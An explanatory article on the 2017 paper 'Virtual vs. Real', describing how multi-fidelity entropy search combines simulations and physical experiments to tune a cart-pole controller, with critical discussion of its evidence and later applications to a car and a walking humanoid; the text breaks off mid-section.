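# "Virtual vs. Real" (2017): tuning a robot controller with both simulations and physical experiments

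## The tuning problem and the search method behind the paper

A robot's controller is the rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Most controllers have a few adjustable numbers, called parameters, which an engineer usually sets by trying values on the robot. *Virtual vs. Real* (Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to automate this work using both a computer simulation of the robot and experiments on the robot itself. At each step, the method estimates how much each possible simulation or physical experiment would reveal about the best parameters for the real robot, divides that by the time or money it would take, and runs the one with the highest score. On a motorised cart that balances a pole, the method found good controllers with fewer physical experiments than the same kind of search without the simulator.

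The paper has seven authors. Alonso Marco, Philipp Hennig, Stefan Schaal and Sebastian Trimpe worked at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Felix Berkenkamp and Andreas Krause at ETH Zurich, and Angela Schoellig at the University of Toronto. They published it in the proceedings of the 2017 IEEE International Conference on Robotics and Automation (ICRA) in Singapore. According to Marco's doctoral thesis (Marco-Valle (2020), in *Bayesian Optimization in Robot Learning*), which devotes a chapter to the method, he led the project, wrote the paper and ran the experiments, with help and advice from the others.

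### Why tuning needs the real robot

Tuning controllers by hand is an old and persistent problem. In the 1990s about 90% of industrial controllers were of the PID type, a simple design with three gains to set, and many control loops in industry performed poorly. Marco-Valle gives some of the reasons. Nobody retunes the parameters as the hardware wears, technicians are told to stop at "good enough", and companies treat the labour as a fixed cost. The surveys date from 1993 and 2006, so they may not describe today's factories, but the task is as difficult as it was then. Intuition stops helping beyond about three parameters, and a systematic grid search soon becomes impractical. With ten values per parameter, two parameters need 100 trials and four need 10,000. At two minutes a trial, 10,000 trials would take about two weeks of nonstop balancing.

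Trials on a robot are expensive in other ways too. Nobody can speed up a physical experiment as they can a computation, each run wears the hardware, and a bad controller can break something. It helps to keep two quantities apart here, as the 2017 paper does. The *cost* $J$ measures how badly a controller performs, so lower is better. The *effort* $t$ is what one evaluation takes in time or money. The parameters go by the symbol $\theta$, and the goal is the setting with the lowest cost on the real system:

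$$\theta_{\min} \in \operatorname*{argmin}_{\theta \in \mathcal{D}} J(\theta)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the range of settings the engineer is willing to consider. There is no formula for $J$, so the only way to learn its value at some $\theta$ is to run the robot with that setting and compute the cost from the recorded motion. This measurement is noisy.

Most robots come with a simulator, often a by-product of their design. Minimising the cost in the simulator is convenient, but it finds the best setting for the simulated robot, which may not suit the real one. A model leaves out some of the friction, gets masses and lengths slightly wrong, and treats sensors and motors as better than they are. Engineers call this mismatch the reality gap. If the gap is small, the simulated optimum may need only a little adjustment, but if it is large, a controller that balances a pole perfectly in simulation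 can let the real one fall. Simulation alone cannot show how large the gap is.

### Predicting the cost of untried settings

Because so few trials are possible, each should also improve the predictions for untried settings. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that uses trials this way and gives an uncertainty with every prediction. It treats the cost at each setting as a random variable and assumes that the costs at any finite collection of settings follow a joint normal distribution. Two functions specify that distribution before any trials are run. The prior mean $m(\theta)$ is the expected cost at a setting, and the kernel $k(\theta,\theta')$ is the covariance between the costs at two settings, which usually shrinks as the settings get further apart.

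After $n$ trials, the predicted cost at a new setting $\theta^*$ and the variance of that prediction are

$$\mu_n(\theta^*) = m(\theta^*) + \mathbf{k}_n(\theta^*)\,\mathbf{K}_n^{-1}\,\hat{\mathbf{y}}_n$$

$$\sigma_n^2(\theta^*) = k(\theta^*,\theta^*) - \mathbf{k}_n(\theta^*)\,\mathbf{K}_n^{-1}\,\mathbf{k}_n^{\mathrm{T}}(\theta^*)$$

The vector $\hat{\mathbf{y}}_n$ lists how far each measured cost was above or below the prior mean. The vector $\mathbf{k}_n(\theta^*)$ holds the covariances between the new setting and each of the tried ones, so that similar settings count for more. The matrix $\mathbf{K}_n$ contains the covariances among the tried settings, with the noise variance of each measurement added on the diagonal. Its inverse gives noisy measurements less weight and keeps two nearly identical trials from counting as independent evidence. In the second formula, $k(\theta^*,\theta^*)$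 is the uncertainty before any trial, and the term after the minus sign is how much the trials have reduced it.

For example, suppose the prior mean is 5, the prior variance is 1, and one noise-free trial gives a cost of 3. At a nearby setting whose covariance with the tried one is 0.8, the predicted cost is 5 + 0.8 × (3 − 5) = 3.4 and the variance falls to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. At a distant setting with a covariance of 0.1, the predicted cost is 4.8 and the variance is 0.99, both close to their prior values.

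The measured costs appear only in the first formula. For a given kernel, one can therefore calculate before a trial exactly how much the trial will reduce the uncertainty everywhere, but not which way the predictions will move.

All this depends on the kernel being roughly right. The squared exponential kernel, a common choice, assumes a very smooth cost function, while the Matérn family allows rougher ones. Marco-Valle concedes that choosing a kernel before collecting data relies largely on intuition, and that a poor choice can lead to more robot experiments and worse tuning.

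Bayesian optimization puts this model inside a loop:

1. Run a trial and compute its cost.
2. Update the Gaussian process with the result.
3. Score the possible next settings with an acquisition function, a formula for how useful a trial there would be.
4. Run the setting with the highest score, and repeat until the budget runs out or the predictions settle.

Step 3 may involve thousands of calculations, but they use only the model, so the robot can stand idle. A simple acquisition function gives the best score to the settings where $\mu_n(\theta) - \beta\sigma_n(\theta)$ is lowest, where the user picks $\beta$. Settings then score well if they look good or if little is known about them. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) traces the first use of Bayesian optimization on robot hardware to a 2007 study of walking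 gaits and reviews 110 papers that have since used it to tune controllers or robots.

### Entropy search

Most acquisition functions favor trials likely to have low costs. *Virtual vs. Real* builds on one that Hennig and Schuler (2012) designed, in *Entropy Search for Information-Efficient Global Optimization*, to find where the minimum lies, regardless of the costs along the way. When only the final controller matters, a trial that goes badly can be more useful than one that goes well if it rules out a large region.

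The method starts from the probability that a given setting is the best one:

$$p_{\min}(\theta) = \mathbb{P}\big(\theta \in \operatorname*{argmin}_{\theta \in \mathcal{D}} J(\theta)\big)$$

One way to picture $p_{\min}$ is to draw many possible cost curves from the Gaussian process and mark the lowest point of each. $p_{\min}$ is high where many marks fall close together. The marks are scattered over the whole range before any trials, and they cluster in a narrow part of it after enough informative trials.

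Entropy measures that scatter. For a finite list of candidates with probabilities $p_i$, it is $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, in bits. Suppose there are three candidate settings, A, B and C, each with a $p_{\min}$ of 1/3. The entropy is $\log_2 3$, or 1.585 bits, the maximum for three candidates. If a trial of A then changes the probabilities to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy drops to 0.922 bits, so the trial has provided 0.663 bits of information about which setting is best.

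That gain is known only afterwards, and the choice of a trial has to come before it. Entropy search therefore averages over the possible results. The Gaussian process supplies a probability for each cost that the trial might return; each such cost would lead to an updated model, a new $p_{\min}$ and a new entropy. To continue the example, let a trial of A have a one-in-three chance of the good result above, and otherwise leave A at 0.1 and the other two at 0.45 each. The disappointing result still brings the entropy down to 1.369 bits, a gain of 0.216, because it nearly eliminates A. The expected gain is (0.663 + 2 × 0.216) / 3, or about 0.365 bits. Entropy search does this sum for each setting it might try and takes the largest:

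$$\theta_{n+1} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{\theta \in \mathcal{D}} \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta H(\theta)\right]$$

with $\Delta H$ counting a reduction in entropy as positive. The winner need not be the setting that currently looks best. That one has its own name, the best guess, and in the 2017 paper it is the setting with the lowest predicted cost, $\theta_{\mathrm{bg}} = \operatorname{argmin}_{\theta \in \mathcal{D}}\, \mu_n(\theta)$. When the search stops, the best guess is the controller that the engineer keeps.

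For a continuous range of settings, nobody can compute these quantities exactly, and Hennig and Schuler get through with a chain of approximations:

- They replace the continuous range with a limited set of "representer points", 50 by default, and place more of them where the minimum is likely to be.
- Even on those points, the probability that one cost lies below all the others is an integral with no exact solution. They estimate it with expectation propagation, a technique that replaces an awkward distribution with a manageable normal one.
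- They estimate the expected change in entropy with a first-order expansion, which relies on how $p_{\min}$ responds to small changes in the model.
- They look only one trial ahead, since the work of planning a whole series of trials grows exponentially with its length.

They also measure information relative to a uniform distribution over the range, because the plain entropy formula does not carry over to continuous densities. For a finite list of candidates, both measures give the same ranking of trials.

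Hennig and Schuler give a fair defence of the one-step shortcut. A short-sighted choice can waste a trial, but it cannot make the true function impossible to learn later. The dependence on the Gaussian process is harder to avoid. The calculation takes the kernel and noise level as given, so the trial it selects is only the most informative one if both are right. The calculation is also slow, at around ten seconds per decision in their implementation, though that matters little when a single robot run takes longer. Later researchers found variants that need less computation. For particularly noisy problems, Stenger and colleagues now recommend max-value entropy search, which seeks information about the lowest cost itself rather than where it occurs.

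### The 2016 study and two-stage learning

A year before *Virtual vs. Real*, four of its authors and Jeannette Bohg tried entropy search on a robot without using a simulator. In *Automatic LQR Tuning Based on Gaussian Process Global Optimization*, Marco, Hennig and colleagues (2016) had the humanoid robot Apollo balance a pole with one seven-jointed arm. Their controller was a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard design that computes the feedback gains from a simplified linear model of the robot and a set of weights. The weights set how heavily to penalize each kind of deviation and the use of the motors. Marco and colleagues tuned the weights instead of the gains, which kept the number of parameters small and excluded controllers that would fail even on the linear model.

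Each trial lasted two minutes. In the first test, with two parameters and an accurate model, the search began from the standard LQR design and four corner points of the range. After 20 further trials, it had lowered the average cost by 31.9%. This reduction is a fair measure of the reality gap in a favourable case, since the starting controller was the best one obtainable from the best linear model available.

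The researchers then switched to a pole twice as long but kept the old model. The starting controller now failed outright, but 20 trials were again enough to find one that balanced well. A third test, with four parameters and the same wrong model, improved on that result by about another 31.7% after 46 trials, although the researchers had to restart it twice to adjust the search settings. This work and a further test on a squatting humanoid robot make up the third chapter of Marco-Valle's thesis.

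These are single tuning runs, and Marco and colleagues did not compare entropy search with any other method on the robot. They left open whether its advantage on numerical test problems would hold in practice. Whenever a controller exceeded the limits on acceleration or arm position, they stopped the trial and entered a fixed penalty as its cost. In the four-parameter test, such unstable controllers appeared throughout the search. They called this a "prototyping" setting, where experiments serve only to find a good final design. A walking robot that must not fall while it learns would need a different approach.

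The search was inefficient because it made no use of a simulator, which could have identified many of the hopeless controllers with almost no effort. The usual way to use a simulator was two-stage learning, in which all the simulations are done first and learning then continues only on the robot, starting from their result. Cutler and How had reported in 2015 that such a head start improved learning on real robots. Marco and colleagues objected in 2017 that neither this nor the related methods they reviewed explicitly took account of the effort of a robot experiment. In two-stage learning, somebody also has to decide when to stop simulating, typically before knowing how far the simulator can be trusted. If the first robot trials then show that the simulator was badly wrong in one region and accurate in another, it is too late to run the simulations that would exploit this. The 2017 method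 can use both simulations and robot experiments until the search ends.

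## How the method chooses between simulation and experiment

Marco and colleagues named their method multi-fidelity entropy search (MF-ES), where "fidelity" means how accurate an information source is. It extends ordinary entropy search with a Gaussian process that relates simulated costs to real ones, and with a rule for comparing evaluations that take very different amounts of effort.

### A single model for simulator and robot

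The model splits the cost on the real robot into the cost in the simulator and an error:

$$J(\theta) = J_{\mathrm{sim}}(\theta) + J_{\mathrm{err}}(\theta)$$

The method models both parts as unknown functions of the parameters, each with its own independent Gaussian process. Because the error is systematic, repeating a simulation gives the same wrong answer, and averaging does not remove the error.

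To fit both kinds of evaluation into one Gaussian process, Marco and colleagues attach a switch $\delta$ to the parameters, with the value 0 for a simulation and 1 for an experiment. The kernel for two evaluations, $\mathbf{a} = (\theta, \delta)$ and $\mathbf{a}' = (\theta', \delta')$, is

$$k(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{a}') = k_{\mathrm{sim}}(\theta,\theta') + \delta\delta'\,k_{\mathrm{err}}(\theta,\theta')$$

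The product $\delta\delta'$ equals 1 only if both evaluations are experiments, which gives these covariances:

| Pair of evaluations | Covariance |
|---|---|
| Two simulations | $k_{\mathrm{sim}}$ |
| A simulation and an experiment | $k_{\mathrm{sim}}$ |
| Two experiments | $k_{\mathrm{sim}} + k_{\mathrm{err}}$ |

A simulation and an experiment share only the simulated part of the cost. Two experiments also share the simulator's error, so an experiment at one setting helps predict how wrong the simulator is at similar settings. The usual prediction formulas apply unchanged, with separate noise levels for simulations and experiments.

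The idea is older than its use in robotics. In *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000) combined slow runs of a complex program with fast runs of simpler versions, using two versions of an oil reservoir simulator as their example. Their autoregressive model multiplies the faster source by a scaling factor before adding the error, which in the notation used here gives $J = \rho J_{\mathrm{sim}} + J_{\mathrm{err}}$. *Bayesian Emulation of Multi-fidelity Earth System Modelling Using Hierarchical Gaussian Processes* (2026) describes $\rho$ as capturing the correlation between the two levels.

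The 2017 model is the special case $\rho = 1$, which restricts what it can learn from simulation. If the real cost were always twice the simulated cost, a model with $\rho = 2$ could predict it exactly from simulation. The 2017 model would have to treat half of the real cost as an error unrelated to the simulation and learn it from experiments.

Marco and colleagues call their kernel similar to the one Poloczek, Wang and Frazier presented in *Multi-Information Source Optimization* (2016). In the 2016 model, the true objective is the base, and each approximate source equals that objective plus a separate discrepancy. The 2017 model uses the simulation as the base instead. Before any data are collected, the real objective is therefore more uncertain than the simulated one in the 2017 model, but less uncertain in the 2016 model. The 2016 form suits several simulators with unrelated faults because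 they don't have to be ranked by accuracy. Marco and colleagues write that their approach also extends easily to more sources, but they work it out for only one simulator.

### What one simulation reveals

Before any evaluation in their cart-pole experiments, Marco and colleagues expected a cost of 0.04 in the simulator and an error of 0.02, so they expected a cost of 0.06 on the real system. They set the prior variance to $1.6 \times 10^{-5}$ for the simulator and $3.84 \times 10^{-4}$ for the error. These add up to $4 \times 10^{-4}$, so the simulator accounts for 4% of the prior variance of the real cost.

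The following table shows values calculated from those settings for one choice of controller parameters. The last two rows each start from the first row.

| | Predicted real cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evaluation | 0.060 | 0.0200 |
| After a simulation with a cost of 0.030 | 0.050 | 0.0196 |
| After an experiment with a cost of 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.0002 |

The simulated cost was 0.010 lower than expected, so the predicted real cost falls by the same amount. The uncertainty hardly changes, because nearly all of it is about the simulator's error. More simulations cannot bring the standard deviation at this setting below 0.0196. An experiment directly measures the sum of the simulated cost and the error, so the only uncertainty left is from measurement noise.

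The shift has this size because $\rho$ is fixed at 1. A user who trusted the simulator even less could raise the error variance, which would increase the stated uncertainty, but the simulation would still move the prediction by the full 0.010.

Simulations can still help a great deal in finding a minimum, which depends on differences in cost between settings. If a simulator understated every cost by 0.02, its best setting would also be the best on the robot. The kernel $k_{\mathrm{err}}$ can encode a similar assumption, that the error changes slowly across the range, so most of it cancels when the search compares neighbouring settings.

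### Information per unit of effort

MF-ES still aims to reduce the entropy of $p_{\min}$, but it computes $p_{\min}$ only for the real system, with the switch fixed at $\delta = 1$. A simulation therefore counts as useful only to the extent that it helps locate the real system's minimum, rather than the simulator's.

If the search simply took the most informative evaluation, Marco and colleagues point out, it would always choose an experiment, since a simulation reveals only part of the cost. "Always" is slightly too strong. A noise-free simulation could be the more informative of the two if the robot's measurements were very noisy, or if the error jumped about from one setting to the next. But with noise as low as in the table above, a preference for the robot is what one would expect. The rule therefore divides the expected gain by the effort $t_i$ of each source:

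$$\operatorname*{argmax}_{\theta \in \mathcal{D},\; i \in \{\mathrm{sim},\,\mathrm{exp}\}} \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta H_i(\theta)\right] / t_i$$

A single maximization thus selects both the next setting and whether to try it in simulation or in a physical experiment. On the cart-pole, a simulation took about 1 second and an experiment took 30 seconds. An experiment expected to yield 0.663 bits of information scores 0.663 / 30, or about 0.022 bits per second, so it is chosen only if the best available simulation is expected to yield less than about 0.022 bits. Effort can be measured in seconds or euros, and only the ratio of the two efforts affects the choice.

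This also explains why a search that starts in the simulator eventually moves to the robot. Each simulation leaves less to learn about $J_{\mathrm{sim}}$, so the gain from the next one tends to shrink, but simulations don't reduce the uncertainty about the simulator's error. Eventually, even a thirtieth of the gain from an experiment exceeds the gain from another simulation. The experiment may then make a new region look promising, and simulation can become useful again there.

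The rule counts only information about where the minimum is. If it counted information about the costs themselves, the search would begin on the robot. Each halving of a cost's standard deviation gives one bit of information about that cost, so the experiment in the table yields about 6.6 bits in 30 seconds, or 0.22 bits per second, while the simulation yields about 0.03 bits in 1 second. But most of those 6.6 bits only determine one cost more precisely than is needed to rank it against the others, and precision that cannot change the ranking does not reduce the entropy of $p_{\min}$.

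Marco and colleagues illustrate the rule on a made-up cost function with a single parameter. They start with one experiment and set the effort of a simulation 40% below that of an experiment. The search therefore chooses a simulation if it offers more than 60% of the information expected from the best experiment, and at first it chooses simulations. These reduce the uncertainty about the simulated part of the cost but only some of the uncertainty about the real cost, so the search later switches to experiments. After ten evaluations, its best guess is close to the true minimum. To be chosen, a simulation must be far more informative in this example than in the cart-pole settings, where it only has to offer a thirtieth of the information in an experiment. The example does not include a comparison with a search that uses experiments alone.

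Poloczek and colleagues describe a 2013 method by Swersky, Snoek and Adams that already divided the gain of entropy search by the effort of each query. It used small data sets as a low-effort guide for tuning machine-learning programs. Its kernel assumes the same relation between the sources across all settings, while an additive kernel lets the simulator's error vary from setting to setting. Marco and colleagues present their work as the first to use such a framework for tuning controllers.

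Poloczek and colleagues divide the expected improvement in the best predicted value by effort, rather than information about the minimum. They tested this on an inventory problem with eight parameters and three simulations, which took 0.5, 3.9 and 17.1 units of effort per query. The lowest-effort simulation was biased, differing on average from the most accurate one by about 5% of the best achievable value. Their search typically made 60 to 80 queries before it first used the middle simulation, which was noisy but unbiased. It did clearly better than an updated version of the 2013 method, which used the most accurate simulation once or twice after 100 steps and otherwise stayed with the lowest-effort one. The two methods also use different kernels, so the test can't show which criterion is better.

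Researchers still use the ratio of information to effort. *A Unified Information-Theoretic Approach to Constrained Multi-Fidelity Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) applies it to problems with several objectives and constraints. *A Fused Gaussian Process Bandit Framework for Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2026) calls information-theoretic methods the most active area of research in the field.

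### What the user has to know in advance

Marco and colleagues write that their model is "adaptive to the quality of the simulator". It does adapt in one respect, because an experiment corrects the simulator's bias at nearby settings, and later simulations there will produce more realistic predictions. For example, if the simulation in the table gave 0.030 and an experiment at the same setting then gives 0.070, the error is 0.040, twice what the model expected. At a nearby setting where the error has a correlation of 0.8 with this one, the predicted error rises from 0.020 to 0.036.

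But with a fixed kernel, the measured costs do not affect the uncertainty, so the variance of the error at untried settings would be the same even if the experiment had agreed perfectly with the simulator. To conclude that the simulator is poor in general, the user would have to re-estimate the kernel's own settings, such as the two variances, as data come in. Marco and colleagues mention this possibility and say that switching back to simulations is especially valuable in such cases, but for the cart-pole they chose the kernel's settings from some initial experiments and then kept them fixed.

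Marco-Valle discusses this more openly in his thesis. The simulator's prior variance represents how informative the simulator is, and he argues that this variance has to stay constant because the simulator does not change during the search. He calls this a drawback because it leaves some of the model's flexibility unused. He proposes setting the simulator's variance to a fixed fraction of the real cost's variance and re-estimating only the latter. In the cart-pole settings, that fraction would be 0.04. To find the fraction, he suggests sampling many controllers on both the simulator and the robot and comparing how many succeed on each. The method is supposed to avoid large numbers of robot experiments, so this would make sense only if an engineer could reuse the result for many later tuning tasks.

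The method also requires known effort values for simulations and experiments. According to the 2017 paper, these values need no tuning, because a wrong value wastes evaluations but does not prevent the search from finding the best parameters. The paper gives the example of a simulator effort set too high, which leads to unnecessary experiments. Conversely, as the simulator effort approaches zero, the search stays in the simulator for as long as any simulation is expected to provide any information.

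Marco-Valle adds that some efforts, such as the price of financial assets, are hard to estimate beforehand or may change during the search. Poloczek and colleagues partly address this by making effort a function of the parameters, since experiments under extreme conditions can be harder to run, but the user must still supply or estimate the function. MF-ES uses one effort value per source, so it assigns the same effort to an experiment likely to damage the robot as to a harmless one.

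### Alternating or simulating first

The thesis also discusses a more basic objection, that if simulations take almost no effort, two-stage learning with a very large number of them might do just as well, without a rule for weighing simulations against experiments.

Marco-Valle replies that the number of simulations needed to cover the range grows exponentially with the number of parameters. He cites Rai and colleagues, who tuned a walking controller with nine parameters and treated simulation time as negligible. They ran 100,000 simulations in advance at five seconds each, which amounts to more than five days of computing. This gave fewer than four points per dimension and left large parts of the range unexplored. He argues that MF-ES could fill these gaps as needed during the search.

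The reply is strong for nine parameters but weak for the cart-pole task on which Marco and colleagues tested their method. That task had two parameters and each simulation took one second, so an engineer could run a 30-by-30 grid once, in 15 minutes, and have a nearly complete picture of $J_{\mathrm{sim}}$. Simulating first also doesn't require a grid, because a search inside the simulator can concentrate on promising regions, as it does on a robot.

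A second version of the objection is that a computer can run simulations while the robot is busy. During a 30-second experiment, even a single processor could complete 30 simulations of the cart-pole without delaying anything. MF-ES runs only one evaluation at a time and counts each simulation as taking up time the robot could have spent working. Marco-Valle accepts the point and proposes an extension that would run batches of simulations during experiments.

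Stenger and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote "Virtual vs. Real", recommend choosing how to use a simulator based on its speed. They would build a fast simulator's results into the Gaussian process from the start, through its prior mean or kernel, and use a multi-fidelity method if the simulator is slow. Neither approach is common on hardware so far. Of the 110 studies they reviewed, three reported a prior mean other than zero or a constant, and eight fell into a mixed group of variants that includes multi-fidelity methods.

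Zhao, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Volkswagen and the Technical University of Darmstadt reject alternation for a different reason in *Efficient Learning of Vehicle Controller Parameters via Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2025). They object that continued simulation contradicts the way carmakers develop controllers, in which engineers first design a controller with simplified models and later tune it on a real vehicle. This objection concerns how companies organize their work, so it would hold even if alternating needed fewer tests.

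Zhao and colleagues' method keeps the two stages but carries the simulated data into the second. It uses the model of Kennedy and O'Hagan and estimates $\rho$ from the data. They tuned a steering controller with six parameters on an oval track. In the first stage, they ran 80 simulations, 40 to learn the overall shape of the cost function and 40 to search for its minimum. In the second stage, they evaluated only the real system.

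The first test was entirely in simulation. One vehicle model stood in for the real car, and altered versions of it served as the inaccurate simulators. One version was 300 kg lighter, another had the front axle 10 cm closer to the centre of gravity, and a third had a tyre parameter 3% too high. Within ten evaluations of the "real" model, the search came within about 0.01 of the lowest possible cost, faster than a search without the simulated data. With the tyre parameter off by 10%, the method still did better than the search without simulations but converged noticeably more slowly.

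Seventeen controllers were tested on a Volkswagen Golf GTI, and five failed to complete the lap. The best had a cost of 0.258, compared with 0.351 for the manually tuned controller and 0.282 for the one that had done best in simulation.

The first controller tested on the car was the best, and the method had chosen it from simulated data alone. The next 16 tests found nothing better. The result therefore supports the first stage but provides little evidence about whether learning on the car helped. It also counts somewhat against Marco-Valle's reply, since 80 simulations in six dimensions, equivalent to a grid with only about two points per dimension, were enough to beat the manual tuning.

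Other details of the same test favour alternation. The best controller on the car differed from the best one in simulation by about half the permitted range in two of its six parameters. Half of the simulations had been used to search for the simulator's own minimum. After the first lap showed where a good real controller lay, more simulations around it might have prevented some of the failed laps, but the two-stage design did not allow them. Zhao and colleagues did not run MF-ES on either task, so their results cannot show which approach needs fewer experiments.

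## What the cart-pole experiment and later robot tests showed

The main evidence for MF-ES comes from a laboratory cart-pole experiment, in which Marco and colleagues compared it with ordinary entropy search (ES), which did not use a simulator. Researchers have since adapted the method to a walking humanoid and a robot arm, testing it on harder tasks with many more trials.

### The cart-pole and its controller

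The machine was a commercial one, the Quanser Linear Inverted Pendulum, and the manufacturer's nonlinear model of it served as the simulator. Each trial, real or simulated, covered 30 seconds of balancing and had the cost

$$J = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left(\psi_k^2+0.1\,\dot{\psi}_k^2+s_k^2+\dot{s}_k^2+10^{-1.5}u_k^2\right)$$

Here $s$ is the cart's distance from the centre, $\psi$ is the pole's angle from the vertical, the dotted symbols are their speeds, and $u$ is the motor voltage. The formula averages over all $K$ time steps of a trial. A controller has a high cost if it lets the cart stray from the centre or the pole tilt, moves either of them quickly, or applies large voltages to the motor.

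The controller sets the voltage by multiplying each of the four state values by a gain and adding the results. As in the 2016 study, Marco and colleagues tuned the weights of a linear quadratic regulator (LQR) instead of tuning the gains directly.

A standard algorithm takes a set of weights and computes the gains that would minimize the weighted sum of squared deviations and voltages if the linear model were exact. In a linear model, the next state is a fixed weighted sum of the current state and the voltage. For example, a large weight on the cart's position gives gains that hold the cart close to the centre even if this takes more voltage.

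If the real cart-pole behaved exactly like its linear model, the best design weights would be the ones in the cost formula. Marco and colleagues call this design the nominal controller. It performed very poorly on the real machine, so they let the search change two of the design weights while the cost formula stayed the same:

$$\mathbf{W}_x = \mathrm{diag}(10^{\theta_1},\,1,\,1,\,0.1), \qquad \mathbf{W}_u = 10^{-\theta_2}$$

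The parameter $\theta_1$ ranges from −3 to 2 and sets the weight on the cart's position from 0.001 to 100. The parameter $\theta_2$ ranges from 1 to 5 and sets the weight on the motor voltage from 0.1 down to 0.00001. The nominal controller is $\theta = (0, 1.5)$.

This leaves two parameters to tune instead of four gains. The reduction is much larger on complex robots. For the squatting humanoid in his thesis, Marco-Valle counts 560 gains but only 54 design weights, which he reduced to six by coupling joints that move together. However, the search can only find gains that some choice of the free weights produces. The method also needs a linear model that holds near one posture, which Marco-Valle says rules out walking or jumping.

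A controller counted as unstable if the states or the voltage exceeded set limits. Its trial then received a fixed cost, 0.06 on the real system or 0.04 in simulation. Marco and colleagues set these values above the cost of the worst working controller in preliminary trials. They also used them as the prior means, so the model initially predicted the cost of a failure for every untried controller. The nominal controller balanced the pole between trials and took over whenever a trial became unstable, so nobody had to intervene.

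The search stopped once the predicted cost of its best guess had settled to within a quarter of the error's prior standard deviation over three iterations, and the uncertainty of that prediction had fallen below half that standard deviation. With the paper's settings, these thresholds are about 0.005 and 0.01. Simulations alone cannot bring the uncertainty below 0.0196, so the search could not stop without an experiment at or near its best guess.

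### An example run and the ten-run comparison

In the one run that Marco and colleagues describe in detail, the search began with nine simulations, which identified regions of unstable controllers without any failures on the real robot. It ran its first physical experiment at the 10th iteration, returned to the simulator for three iterations, and stopped after a second experiment at the 14th. The final controller, $\theta = (0.212, 2.42)$, had a cost of 0.0194 when tested on the robot. Its weight on motor voltage was about an eighth of the nominal weight, so the design allowed much stronger motor action.

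They then ran each method ten times. The last row of the table is calculated from the averages, using the paper's effort values of 1 second per simulation and 30 seconds per experiment.

| | MF-ES | ES |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments per run | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Simulations per run | 11.9 | 0 |
| Runs without a stabilizing controller | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Effort per run | 92.9 s | 105 s |

The final controllers from MF-ES were also 33.23% better on average.

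MF-ES needed 23% fewer experiments, but the saving in effort is only about 12% once the simulations are counted. It saved eight experiments across all ten runs, or less than one per run. These totals leave out the preliminary experiments that Marco and colleagues ran to choose the kernel's settings and the penalties. ES needs such settings too, but only MF-ES needs an estimate of how far the simulator is likely to be from reality. For someone tuning a single robot once, even a modest amount of extra preparation could cancel the gain.

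The effort figures also exclude the time the optimizer takes to choose each evaluation. At ten seconds per decision, the speed of Hennig and Schuler's 2012 implementation, MF-ES would spend about 146 seconds per run on decisions and ES about 35. The difference is far larger than the 12 seconds saved. A faster implementation would reduce it. Computing also does not wear out the robot, so MF-ES could still be worthwhile where wear matters more than time.

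### How much the comparison can support

The difference in reliability, 0 failures against 4, looks more impressive than the reduction in experiments, but the evidence for it is only suggestive. If both methods were equally reliable and four of the 20 runs failed by chance, all four failures would fall on the same method about 9% of the time (two-sided Fisher exact test).

The four failures may also account for the whole difference in average cost, because each entered the average as a penalty of 0.06. If the successful controllers from both methods had the same average cost of 0.0267, the average for ES would be 0.4 × 0.06 + 0.6 × 0.0267, or 0.040. MF-ES would then be 33% better, even though its successful controllers were no better on average than those from ES. The percentage also depends on the chosen penalty. With a penalty of 0.10, the same runs would have given an advantage of 52%.

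The stopping rule may have contributed to the failures. The paper mentions no separate stopping rule or prior mean for ES, so this explanation assumes that ES used the same ones as MF-ES. An unstable controller has a cost of 0.06, which is also what the model expects before any trial, so a series of failures leaves the predicted cost at 0.06 everywhere. The predicted cost of the best guess then stays constant, and its uncertainty is also low if the best guess is close to a setting already tried. The search could therefore stop after only failures. Since ES ran only 3.5 experiments on average, this is a plausible explanation for some of the four bad runs, which might have succeeded with a few more experiments. MF-ES was less prone to this problem because successful simulations lower the predicted cost in promising regions.

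A comparison at equal numbers of experiments would help to settle this. It is one of the things Stenger and colleagues ask for in their 2026 guidelines, which recommend reporting performance throughout the search as well as at the end. They also recommend:

- using the same random seeds and starting trials for each method;
- reporting medians and quartiles, since a few bad runs can distort an average;
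- testing paired results with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test;
- choosing the model's settings without using information from the final test;
- including a simple baseline that spreads its trials evenly over the range;
- removing parts of a method one at a time to see which of them matter.

The guidelines came nine years after the experiment, and ten hardware runs per method clearly improved on the single runs of 2016. But following the last two items would have made a real difference. In the example run, the search ran three simulations after its first experiment, and Marco and colleagues point out that simple two-stage learning could not reproduce this pattern. However, they did not run a two-stage search, so the experiment does not show whether the pattern helped. They also did not report how the controller that did best in simulation performed on the robot. If the simulator was accurate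 enough, that controller might have needed no further tuning.

Stenger and colleagues illustrate their advice with a small test on a simulated cart-pole with four parameters, using 20 seeds per method and 40 evaluations per run. Expected improvement, which favours trials likely to beat the best cost so far, reached a median cost of 4,310. Max-value entropy search reached 4,321, and evenly spread trials reached 4,647. Expected improvement beat the evenly spread trials by a statistically significant margin, but the difference between the two Bayesian methods was not significant. This is a reason to doubt that entropy was essential to the 2017 result, since a simpler acquisition function with the same model of simulator and robot might have done as well.

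### A walking humanoid

Rodriguez, Brandenburger and Behnke at the University of Bonn gave MF-ES a harder test in *Combining Simulations and Real-robot Experiments for Bayesian Optimization of Bipedal Gait Stabilization* (2018). Using code that Marco provided, they tuned the gait of a 92 cm humanoid robot. The robot already had a basic walking pattern and corrective movements, such as tilting its ankles or swinging its arms when its body leaned. The parameters controlled how strongly these movements responded to a lean. In each trial the robot walked on the spot for three seconds and then forward at 0.3 m/s. The cost function measured how far its body tilted from the intended posture, with a penalty for very large parameter values.

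Rodriguez and colleagues made two changes to the method. Their simulator could give different results for the same parameters, so they averaged several simulated walks for each evaluation. They also replaced the stopping rule with one that ended the search when the expected information from the next evaluation, smoothed over recent iterations, fell below a threshold. Under this rule, a run of identical failures would not by itself end the search.

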